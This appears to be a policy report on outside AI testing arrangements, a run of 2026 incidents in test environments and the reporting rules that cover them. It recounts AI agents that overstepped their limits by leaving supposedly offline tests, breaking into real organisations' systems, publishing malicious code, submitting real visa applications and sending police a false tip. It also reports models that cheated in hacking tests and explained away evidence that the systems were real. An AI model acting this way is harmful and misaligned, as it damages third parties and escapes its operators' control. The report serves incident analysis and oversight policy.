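Evaluators depend on developers for access even when developers don't pay them. METR tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 in 2026 under unpaid agreements. It wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR could therefore reject wording it disagreed with, but an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason not to do this too often.

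METR's terms vary from one job to the next. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR noted that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report but used neither right, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

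The trade-off between access and openness is sharpest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw far more internal information than in an ordinary pre-release test and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

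This compromise is reasonable, since the alternative may have been no access. Readers can see how much evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access would be especially useful.

Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, according to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The evaluators choose their own methods, but Google DeepMind's staff review the results, rate how serious they are and write the reports. OpenAI likewise decided which jailbreaks from the four red-teaming firms were serious enough to count. Control over the severity ratings may matter more than the fee, because an evaluator, paid or not, can more easily embarrass its client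 if it publishes its own conclusions than if it sends its findings to the client for rating.

Evaluators that refuse payment still need staff and computers, and if donors will not pay for these, fewer organisations can afford to test. Working for several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on each, but it concentrates testing among a few evaluators. Irregular and SecureBio both work with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a weakness in either evaluator's methods could affect what the public knows about two of the leading developers at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* mentions Irregular's part in a misconfigured test of Anthropic's models in 2026.

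### Attempts to set common terms

In the autumn of 2026, developers began making broader promises about outside assessment. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves most practical questions to individual contracts, including how long a test lasts and who can edit the report.

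Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, reports that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic's expectations of evaluators include expertise in how tests go wrong and independence from the company. Evaluators should not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally.

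Employee-like access would solve some of the problems of short tests. A team already inside the company can prepare before a model is ready, follow it through several versions and check the records behind a benchmark score. It can also look at models the company uses only internally. But people who work alongside a developer's staff every day may come to share their assumptions and make similar mistakes, so outside testers who arrive later with their own methods would still be needed.

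The terms are also Anthropic's own, and it can change them. They do not bind OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so an evaluator that works with all three may have to negotiate three times. If five developers each worked with the same nine evaluators, they would need 45 agreements. With a standard contract, lawyers would settle the main terms once, and each pair would then agree only on the model, the dates and the dangers to test. As with the 8+3 form, common wording alone would save little, so the contract would have to settle the points that cause the most trouble, which are a minimum test period, access to the final version and the evaluator's right to publish. METR's right to disclose redactions would be a good clause to copy, because it reveals none of the developer's secrets.

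## The 2026 testing incidents and what evaluators told one another

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered a fault in hacking tests run by Irregular, one of the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's agents had gone online during tests that were supposed to be offline and broken into real organisations' systems. Agents from OpenAI, Meta and Google had done the same. Within days, agents that the British institute was testing tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code.

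### Who knew, and when

The first public warning came from a separate incident. In early July, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a chronology of such cases, the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face reported it on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Anthropic then began searching the records of its own tests.

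| Test | Happened | Noticed | Told privately | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Organisations attacked | 9 September |
| Irregular, three other Anthropic models | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the organisations attacked, from 27 July | 30 July |
| Irregular, Google's Gemini | May | By late July | Google, late July | 18 September |
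| Irregular, OpenAI models | Not stated | By late July | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August |
| Irregular, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | By late July | Meta, late July | 5 August |
| British institute, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August; the software platform GitHub, before publication | 4 August |

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most precise dates. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and found three incidents the next day. OpenAI (2026) gave the dates when Irregular and the British institute informed it. Meta said much less. Reuters covered its announcement in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Huo called the announcement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox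 error* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Meta promised a full retrospective after its investigation.

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July led to several private disclosures. It prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI learned of this second problem within eight days of its announcement, partly because it had been open about the first.

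The public waited longer to learn of the incidents. Google confirmed its own 50 days after Anthropic's announcement, and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that all four developers had known since late July.

### Causes that recurred

| Cause | Irregular's tests | British test |
|---|---|---|
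| Live internet access | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Unclear limits | Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but not which systems were off limits | Instructions named the permitted networks, but not what agents could do on the internet |
| Reduced safeguards | Anthropic and OpenAI models ran without their usual protections | The institute switched off the developers' filters against hacking |
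| Faulty tasks | A fictional company had a real company's name | Some instructions wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution |
| Late detection | Anthropic mostly checked samples of test records afterwards | General security monitoring raised the alarm |

Reduced safeguards are normal in tests of hacking ability, which makes the other controls more important.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario, for which its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the problem probably went beyond one badly chosen name. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that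 the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

Irregular also has little time to check each set-up, because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. The attacks were rare and usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring software was of limited use because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave suspiciously.

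Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found attacks on real organisations in six, or about one in 23,500. Reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have given someone a 4% chance of finding one. Once Anthropic knew to look for internet access, it found three incidents within a day or so. Even then it missed a set of records, and it found the January incident only while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently.

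### Whether an earlier warning could have helped

The Irregular incidents with known dates happened between January and May or soon after, and nobody is known to have noticed them before late July. An agreement to share information could not have helped until someone noticed them. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at the time, Irregular would have had about three months to close the connection before the next known attack. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because the same tester had built all four tests.

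There may have been other signs in the spring. Willison describes reports by outside researchers and by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that OpenAI's agents had been misusing public websites since May. These agents were apparently being trained rather than tested. The reports appeared only in September and October, and it is unclear when OpenAI first noticed.

The British institute could have been warned in time. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July and found its incidents on 24 July, and the institute's test began on Saturday 25 July. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 had published malicious code on a public software site. The British institute then gave Mythos 5 internet access in 43 of its 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

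Anthropic's timeline lists only Irregular and the attacked organisations as notified before 30 July. It contacted them on a Monday, three days after the discovery. That is quick by ordinary standards, but the British test had been running since Saturday, so a warning on Monday could at best have ended it a day early.

It is less certain that the institute would have acted on an earlier warning. Irregular's clients had not known that their agents were online, whereas the institute had connected its agents deliberately. On 21 July it had published a post reporting that models cheated in all its hacking tests, and it could read OpenAI's announcement of the same day. The institute later acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with older models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This suggests that general warnings were not enough. News that the model it was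 about to test had attacked real systems might have been more persuasive.

Google's silence probably did less harm to other testers. Irregular had informed its affected clients by the end of July and fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement, so an earlier statement from Google would not have prevented any of the known incidents. But it could have helped testers who were not Irregular's clients see how common the problem was.

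### What the British institute changed

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, then reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten. The institute found no evidence of real harm but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

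The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and changed how it runs them. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and new network controls limit what agents can reach. The institute is adding live monitors that can block actions outside a test's limits. Staff also check beforehand that an agent can solve the task by the intended route, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to try something forbidden.

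By 1 October the AI Security Institute had resumed most of this work. That day it published an update on its security changes and what remained to be done, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. These publications let other evaluators learn from the incident without being party to any agreement.

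Anthropic reached similar conclusions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and restarted them under new conditions. Testers must keep agents offline by default, check the connection before every test, state what is off limits and monitor runs live. Anthropic also wants limits phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An agent that reads the description and then finds itself online may conclude that the internet is part of the simulation.

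Irregular is preparing a paper on good practice, to which OpenAI plans to contribute. OpenAI also promised to review its rules for outside testing and to bring together institutes, evaluators and other developers. The advice published so far is encouragingly consistent on most points, but it comes from separate efforts, much like the eight needs assessment initiatives under way in humanitarian aid in 2010.

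### Channels that already existed

Anthropic and OpenAI already had private working relationships with the American and British institutes. OpenAI described "rapid feedback loops" for fixing flaws and joint attempts to get past its biological safeguards. Anthropic credited the institutes with finding new kinds of jailbreak. UK AISI said both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. These arrangements were designed to find weaknesses in a developer's products, and it is less clear who should pass on news of a fault in someone else's test.

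The institutes also had channels to one another, so they knew whom to call. Britain and the United States had agreed in 2024 to share research and access to models, and Britain and Australia had agreed in May 2026 to work together on good practice in testing. On 23 July, the day Anthropic began its search, the British institute published its account of the Network's meeting in Seoul. At about the same time, it and the American institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The British institute had also done research with Irregular earlier in the year, so it had contacts there too.

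The organisations did use some of these contacts, but mostly after the incidents. On 3 August, six days after stopping the test and one day before publishing, the British institute told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident. It had needed some of that time to work out what had happened. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers as well as those involving OpenAI's own models, which made it an informal link between competitors. Developers may also have warned one another without disclosing it.

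The participants seem to have found the arrangements inadequate. OpenAI promised "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside testing. Irregular, which had dealt with all four developers, called for better ways for organisations to coordinate and for rules, agreed in advance, on sharing detailed test records. Negotiating such rules during an emergency is slow because each record may contain a client's secrets and a victim's data.

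Public databases cannot fill this role on their own. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), dates from 6 August, the day after Meta's announcement. The monitor can help researchers find patterns across incidents, but testers deciding whether to stop a test today would need to hear sooner.

METR could compare the incidents directly if both reviews go ahead. Its agreement with Anthropic covers records from outside the period of the attacks and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. The British institute also planned to have METR review its incident. Reviewing both would give METR evidence that Anthropic and the institute could not easily get from each other.

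### Reasons to withhold, and a reply

The organisations had understandable reasons for caution. Breaking into a computer is a crime in many countries, and a developer's lawyers may not want the company to admit that its model did so before they know the facts. Victims may also still be vulnerable. When Anthropic went public, it had not yet managed to reach one of the three victims, and naming that victim could have attracted other attackers. Evaluators also have duties to their clients, and Irregular delayed its report until the developers concerned had commented publicly.

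Organisations that disclose an incident can also expect criticism, which might lead a developer watching to say nothing. Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta dated 7 August, two days after the company's announcement, that called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and urged federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. The British institute was open about its mistakes and published some of its test instructions, yet *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers attacked it online for allowing internet access so soon after the Hugging Face incident.

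Google gave a different reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reports from The Verge and the Wall Street Journal, Google considered the incidents "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, meaning the model had not acted against its intended aims. Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's system. Even if this is a fair reason not to alarm the public, it is a poor reason not to tell other testers, who needed to know about the open connection however well the model had behaved.

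Most of these objections apply to details that other testers do not need. A useful message on 24 July could have been as short as "A test we thought was offline had internet access, and an agent attacked a real system. Check your connections and pause similar tests." It would not have identified the victim, described the method of attack or included any records. Anthropic's longer announcement six days later took much the same approach, explaining the causes without naming the organisations attacked.

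A short message can still be wrong about the causes. On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, after further tests, it withdrew that judgement and now thought the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. But its first account was right about the open connection, which testers could fix immediately. An early message is safer if it reports such facts and leaves the model's motives for later.

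Leaving out the developer's name is harder. Anonymity would reduce the legal and political risk, but the British institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so it had little to learn from a message about an accidental connection. The most useful fact for the institute was that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and naming the model reveals that the developer is Anthropic.

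## Standards and reporting duties for AI developers

When outside tests went wrong in the summer of 2026, developers and evaluators had to decide for themselves whom to warn and how soon. Several governments already had rules on reporting such incidents, and the United States has since added its own demand. Standards bodies are also writing rules for managing and testing AI. These rules cover much the same facts about a model, but the bodies that write them answer to different authorities, so a developer that sells its models worldwide has to read them all.

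### Who writes the technical rules

ISO and the IEC run a joint committee, SC 42, which writes standards for all kinds of AI, from factory robots to chatbots. Delegates from national standards organisations draft the standards and vote on them. CEN and CENELEC write standards for the AI Act through their own joint committee, JTC 21. The United States relies more on NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, whose guidance is free to read.

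| Body | Examples of what it has published | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee (SC 42) | Terminology (2022), risk management and management systems (2023), impact assessment (2025) | Voluntary; auditors can certify a company against the management standard |
| European committee (JTC 21) | Quality management (2026) | Voluntary; a company that follows it gets a legal presumption of compliance |
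| NIST and CAISSI | General framework for AI risk (2023), draft guide to benchmark tests (2026), practices for handling incidents (2026) | Voluntary |

A company can hold an ISO/IEC management certificate and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor checks whether the company has sound procedures, not whether each decision was right. The European quality management standard also covers procedures and applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Commission has endorsed a separate code of practice for general-purpose models. The formal standards give developers little guidance on how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities.

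### Why the European standards were late

The Commission originally asked for the European standards by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months late. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The AI Act as passed in 2024 had set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems. On that timetable, companies had three weeks to study the standard before the rules began, and following it gave them no legal protection for the first ten weeks of the rules.

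A newsletter post by adamleonsmith, in *What happened*, gives several reasons for the delay. The Commission had asked for many complex standards on a tight timetable, and the standards bodies had limited resources. JTC 21 is unusually large and varied for a European standards committee, so it takes a long time to agree. The committee also could not simply copy international standards, because the AI Act contains requirements that none of them covers. The ISO/IEC management standard, for example, is mainly about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people.

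A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members and others comment on a draft, and then a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the vote (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee would address the comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure.

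The shortcut gives companies a standard sooner, but one that is known to need more work, so a company that builds its procedures around the first version may soon have to change them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission also has to review each standard before it can have legal effect. Even with the shortcut, nearly a year passed between the announcement and the day the quality management standard took effect, which is enough time for a developer to release several models.

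### How the standards bodies work together

ISO and CEN have an agreement that lets them share drafts and adopt each other's texts, and so do the IEC and CENELEC. JTC 21 has adopted the international terminology standard in this way. Where the AI Act requires something different, the committee writes its own text. It is also planning a guide, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which will explain how the European standards relate to one another but will contain no requirements.

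A private organisation, ANSI, represents the United States in ISO. NIST is not a member, but its staff take part through ANSI. NIST has published a table that matches its risk framework to the ISO/IEC management standard. In 2025 it began a pilot in which it drafts a standard, collects public comments and hands the result to a standards body to finish.

This cooperation prevents some duplication, but each body wants its own text to become the basis for everyone else's. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary told the US AI institute to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST later wrote that the institute would use the international Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. No one is responsible for removing overlaps between these texts.

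### One benchmark test under several texts

The texts differ widely in how they cover benchmark tests. In 2022 ISO and the IEC published a specification for measuring how well machine learning sorts things into categories. NIST's draft guide and the Network's 2026 guidance deal with automated tests of language models. The EU code of practice covers tests of models that could pose large-scale risks, whatever the method.

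All of the guidance documents agree on the basics. Testers should decide what they want to measure, make sure the result reflects it, and keep enough records for somebody else to repeat the test. The Network built its guidance on NIST's draft, so the two texts largely repeat each other. An evaluator that follows one has probably done most of what the other recommends, so the repetition mainly adds reading time.

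The texts differ more on what a good score means. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 120 of 200 chemistry questions about dangerous substances correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 60. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures, but 86% if the tester leaves them out. The ISO/IEC specification is of little help because it deals with systems such as spam filters and face recognition, which do not normally refuse to answer. Under the Network's guidance, the tester chooses a method that suits the purpose and explains it. The EU code is stricter for a test like this, because it requires developers to bring out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. A tester following the code would want to know how the model would have answered the 60 questions it refused.

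The Network and the EU code also differ on who sees the results. The Network has left open what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret. Under the EU code, developers send the AI Office a report on the model, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough for the office to see what kind of test was run, but too few to check the score.

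### Four sets of reporting rules

Technical standards mostly cover how developers work, while reporting rules cover what they have to disclose. Four sets of reporting rules matter most for the largest developers.

| Rules | Who answers | Who receives the answers | Deadline after a serious incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | EU AI Office | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use since August 2025; Commission able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 |
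| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, with more duties for large ones | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | The public | None | Voluntary since its launch in February 2025 |
| US statement of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | Federal government | "Immediately" | Officials call it compulsory but have named no penalty |

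The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, a binding law that requires developers of models with large-scale risks to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The code gives signatories detailed instructions on how to do this, while other developers must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

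California's law relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and update it every year. They must also send the state incident reports and regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models. Brookings, an American think tank, sees this as a "continuous feedback loop" instead of a single check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies ways to verify what the companies report. California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

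The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they deal with risks. It grew out of talks among the G7 governments in Hiroshima in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers but does not grade them, and developers are not legally required to respond.

### The American demand of October 2026

The American rule began with a mistake in one of Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into its systems. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

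Anthropic told the government about these incidents in October. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded on 9 October with a statement to all AI companies, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Under the statement, companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and prevent a repeat. The officials called this process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that the officials had not explained how they would enforce it.

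The government has since added detail, but little law. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the reporting system. It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has 120 days, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

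On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers and for organisations that test their models. One is to notify the government. This means that within a week, one part of the government had called notification compulsory and another had listed it as optional.

By mid-November the task force had advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they disclosed critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. Michael was still working with companies on a standard procedure. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*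 (2026). One goal is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. No common federal form for reporting incidents appears to be public yet.

### Ten questions compared

The table below groups the main subjects of the four sets of rules into ten questions. For the United States, it includes only the statement of 9 October, not the voluntary practices.

| Question | EU code | California | OECD | US statement |
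|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the developer deal with incidents? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happened in a particular incident? | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| How will the developer prevent a repeat? | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| How does it look for dangerous abilities? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| What safeguards does it use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| How does it protect its models from theft? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
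| What part do outside experts play in assessing risks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| What do its regular summaries show about risks from internal use? | – | Yes | – | – |
| How much energy did training use? | Yes | – | – | – |
| How can people recognise content made by its models? | – | – | Yes | – |

The four sets of rules contain ten distinct questions. One appears in all four sets, five appear in three, one appears in two, and three appear in only one. A developer that answered every question in every set would give 24 answers, and 14 of them would be unnecessary if a single answer to each question satisfied everyone.

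A common form could save at most that much, and the real figure would be lower. The count also depends on the choice of questions, since broad questions overlap more than narrow ones. Two regulators can also ask about the same subject but need different answers. For an incident report, California's law requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Under the EU code, a developer also describes the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and its response. A developer could therefore shorten its EU report for California, but its California report would lack information the EU needs.

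The reports also have different audiences. The OECD publishes the answers it receives, whereas a report to the EU AI Office can include details that would help an attacker. A developer's lawyers would have to edit the EU report before publication. Common wording would therefore remove only part of the reporting work, as with the 8+3 form in humanitarian aid.

### One incident can produce different duties

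Reporting rules differ most on which incidents count. California officials decided that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The American task force did not exist yet, but OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

The legal definitions help explain this. Under California's law, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure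 and violations of fundamental rights.

Even the European definition leaves gaps. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The version published by LawAI, a legal research institute, adds two examples. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software, and has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Herbosch suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. A company that is unsure whether it has to report an embarrassing event is unlikely to report it.

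The American practices have a much wider definition. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. It counts even if the agent harms nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, that is not a control incident, although it may be an ordinary cyber incident. The visa applications fit this definition well, but they would probably not have met California's threshold.

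The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Near-misses are useful because they are much more common than incidents. For example, an agent that finds an open internet connection and does not use it does no harm, but the next agent may use it. The agencies leave a common scale for incident severity to future work, so two companies could still rate the same event differently.

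Reporting deadlines are hard to compare because the days usually count only from when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but Anthropic could still have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery. Better monitoring of the model would have helped the police more than a shorter deadline.

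### Whether one report can serve several regulators

No regulator appears to routinely accept reports written for another regulator. California's law comes closest. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that follows the designated federal text can then count as complying with the state's reporting duty. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, says it is unclear whether this option would protect the state laws from a federal challenge.

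California does not appear to have designated any federal rule so far. The statement of 9 October would be a poor candidate because it does not define an incident or list what to report. The October practices are more precise, but the state would have to decide whether voluntary advice was as strict as its own law. California would also lose information unless the federal government shared what it learned.

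The laws in California, New York and Illinois are converging. New York's first version differed considerably from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it "neatly into alignment", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, apart from a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a few other differences. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois based its 2026 law on the other two.

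Although the three states' laws are similar, a developer will still send separate reports to California's emergency office, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois emergency management agency. None of the three states is known to accept a report filed with another.

The EU has gone further within its own borders. Once the Commission accepts a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers in all 27 member states, without separate approval of the standard by each national authority. The Commission can do this because the member states gave it the power to decide for all of them. Nobody has that power over the EU, California and the US federal government together.

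### The complaint about repeated work

Industry groups began complaining about repeated reporting before most of these laws took effect. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that California's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates create a new layer of operational burdens" (*California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, 2025). Another trade group, CCIA, pointed to conflicts between the states. At the time, New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gave them 15 days, and the two states set different thresholds for harm.

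CCIA wrote about the New York text before it was amended, so part of its complaint is out of date, but the reporting burden remains. If a serious incident qualifies under the European, Californian and federal rules and takes ten weeks to resolve, the EU code requires at least four reports: a first report, an update at least every four weeks (two in this case) and a final report. The developer must also send at least one report each to California and the federal government, for a total of at least six. From January, New York may require a seventh, with an earlier deadline than California's.

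Nobody appears to have measured how many hours this reporting takes. Six reports are a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They may be a more serious burden on the few engineers who understand what went wrong, because those engineers have to explain it to several officials in the same fortnight that they are trying to stop it happening again. Smaller developers would feel the burden more, but California's heaviest duties apply only to large ones.

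The best argument for separate reports is that the authorities need the information for different purposes. An emergency office needs to know quickly whether people are in danger. The EU AI Office may have to decide whether a model can stay on the market. People who read companies' answers to the OECD want to compare the companies, and American security officials want early warning of attacks on government systems. A single report that served all of them could be long and slow to write, so the emergency office might not get it in time.

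A common form could also require no more than the least demanding authority does. If it kept only the questions shared by all four sets of rules, it would drop nine of the ten in the table. If regulators everywhere had adopted California's threshold, developers would have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack to anyone. Companies would have good reason to lobby for these versions, which would involve the least work and embarrassment.

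Standards could also converge. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, because that is simpler than running a different system in each place. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across states and countries, on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. New York's amendment partly supports this more hopeful view, since the state adopted much of California's text but kept its own shorter deadline.

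Developers may follow the strictest rule on safety frameworks worldwide but report incidents only where the law clearly requires it. A published framework can improve a company's reputation, and writing one good version takes less work than writing three. A candid incident report is riskier because, as Hoefer points out, an account of what failed and what the engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps the next tester. The task force's advice on liability addresses this problem, but it covers only regulatory action by federal agencies, and apparently only for a year.

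### Reports that do not reach other testers

A developer can meet all of these reporting duties without warning any other tester. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a federal workshop in May 2026, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about an event that meets a legal definition. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others to learn from one another and prevent harm. Most laws passed so far concentrate on reporting.

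In the incidents of summer 2026, other testers would have gained more from information sharing. GovAI notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but that the public did not learn of the incidents through them. It also criticises the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident.

The voluntary American practices are broader. They encourage companies to report to affected parties and the public as well as the government, and Hoefer notes that they provide channels for sharing near-misses with the three agencies. They also apply to outside evaluators, which the statement of 9 October does not mention. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended the May workshop, and lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the subjects for future work. It does not yet name anyone who would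 pass one company's report to the others.

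## Proposals for dividing the work and sharing results

Proposals for an intermediary to pass information between testers predate the incidents of 2026. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that the Network could eventually have a body that acts as a clearing house for information. Their paper was one of several that appeared in autumn 2024, shortly before the institutes first met. The Future Society, a think tank, published *Safer together* (2024) on the OECD's AI policy site. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft funded, put nine questions to the members and recommended an answer to each.

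| Proposal in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on common testing methods (CSIS) | Partly done, with shared principles and a guide to automated benchmarks |
| Meet about every six months (CSIS) | Roughly done |
| Consider listing the risks the Network will test (CSIS) | Unsettled; what to test first is still an open question |
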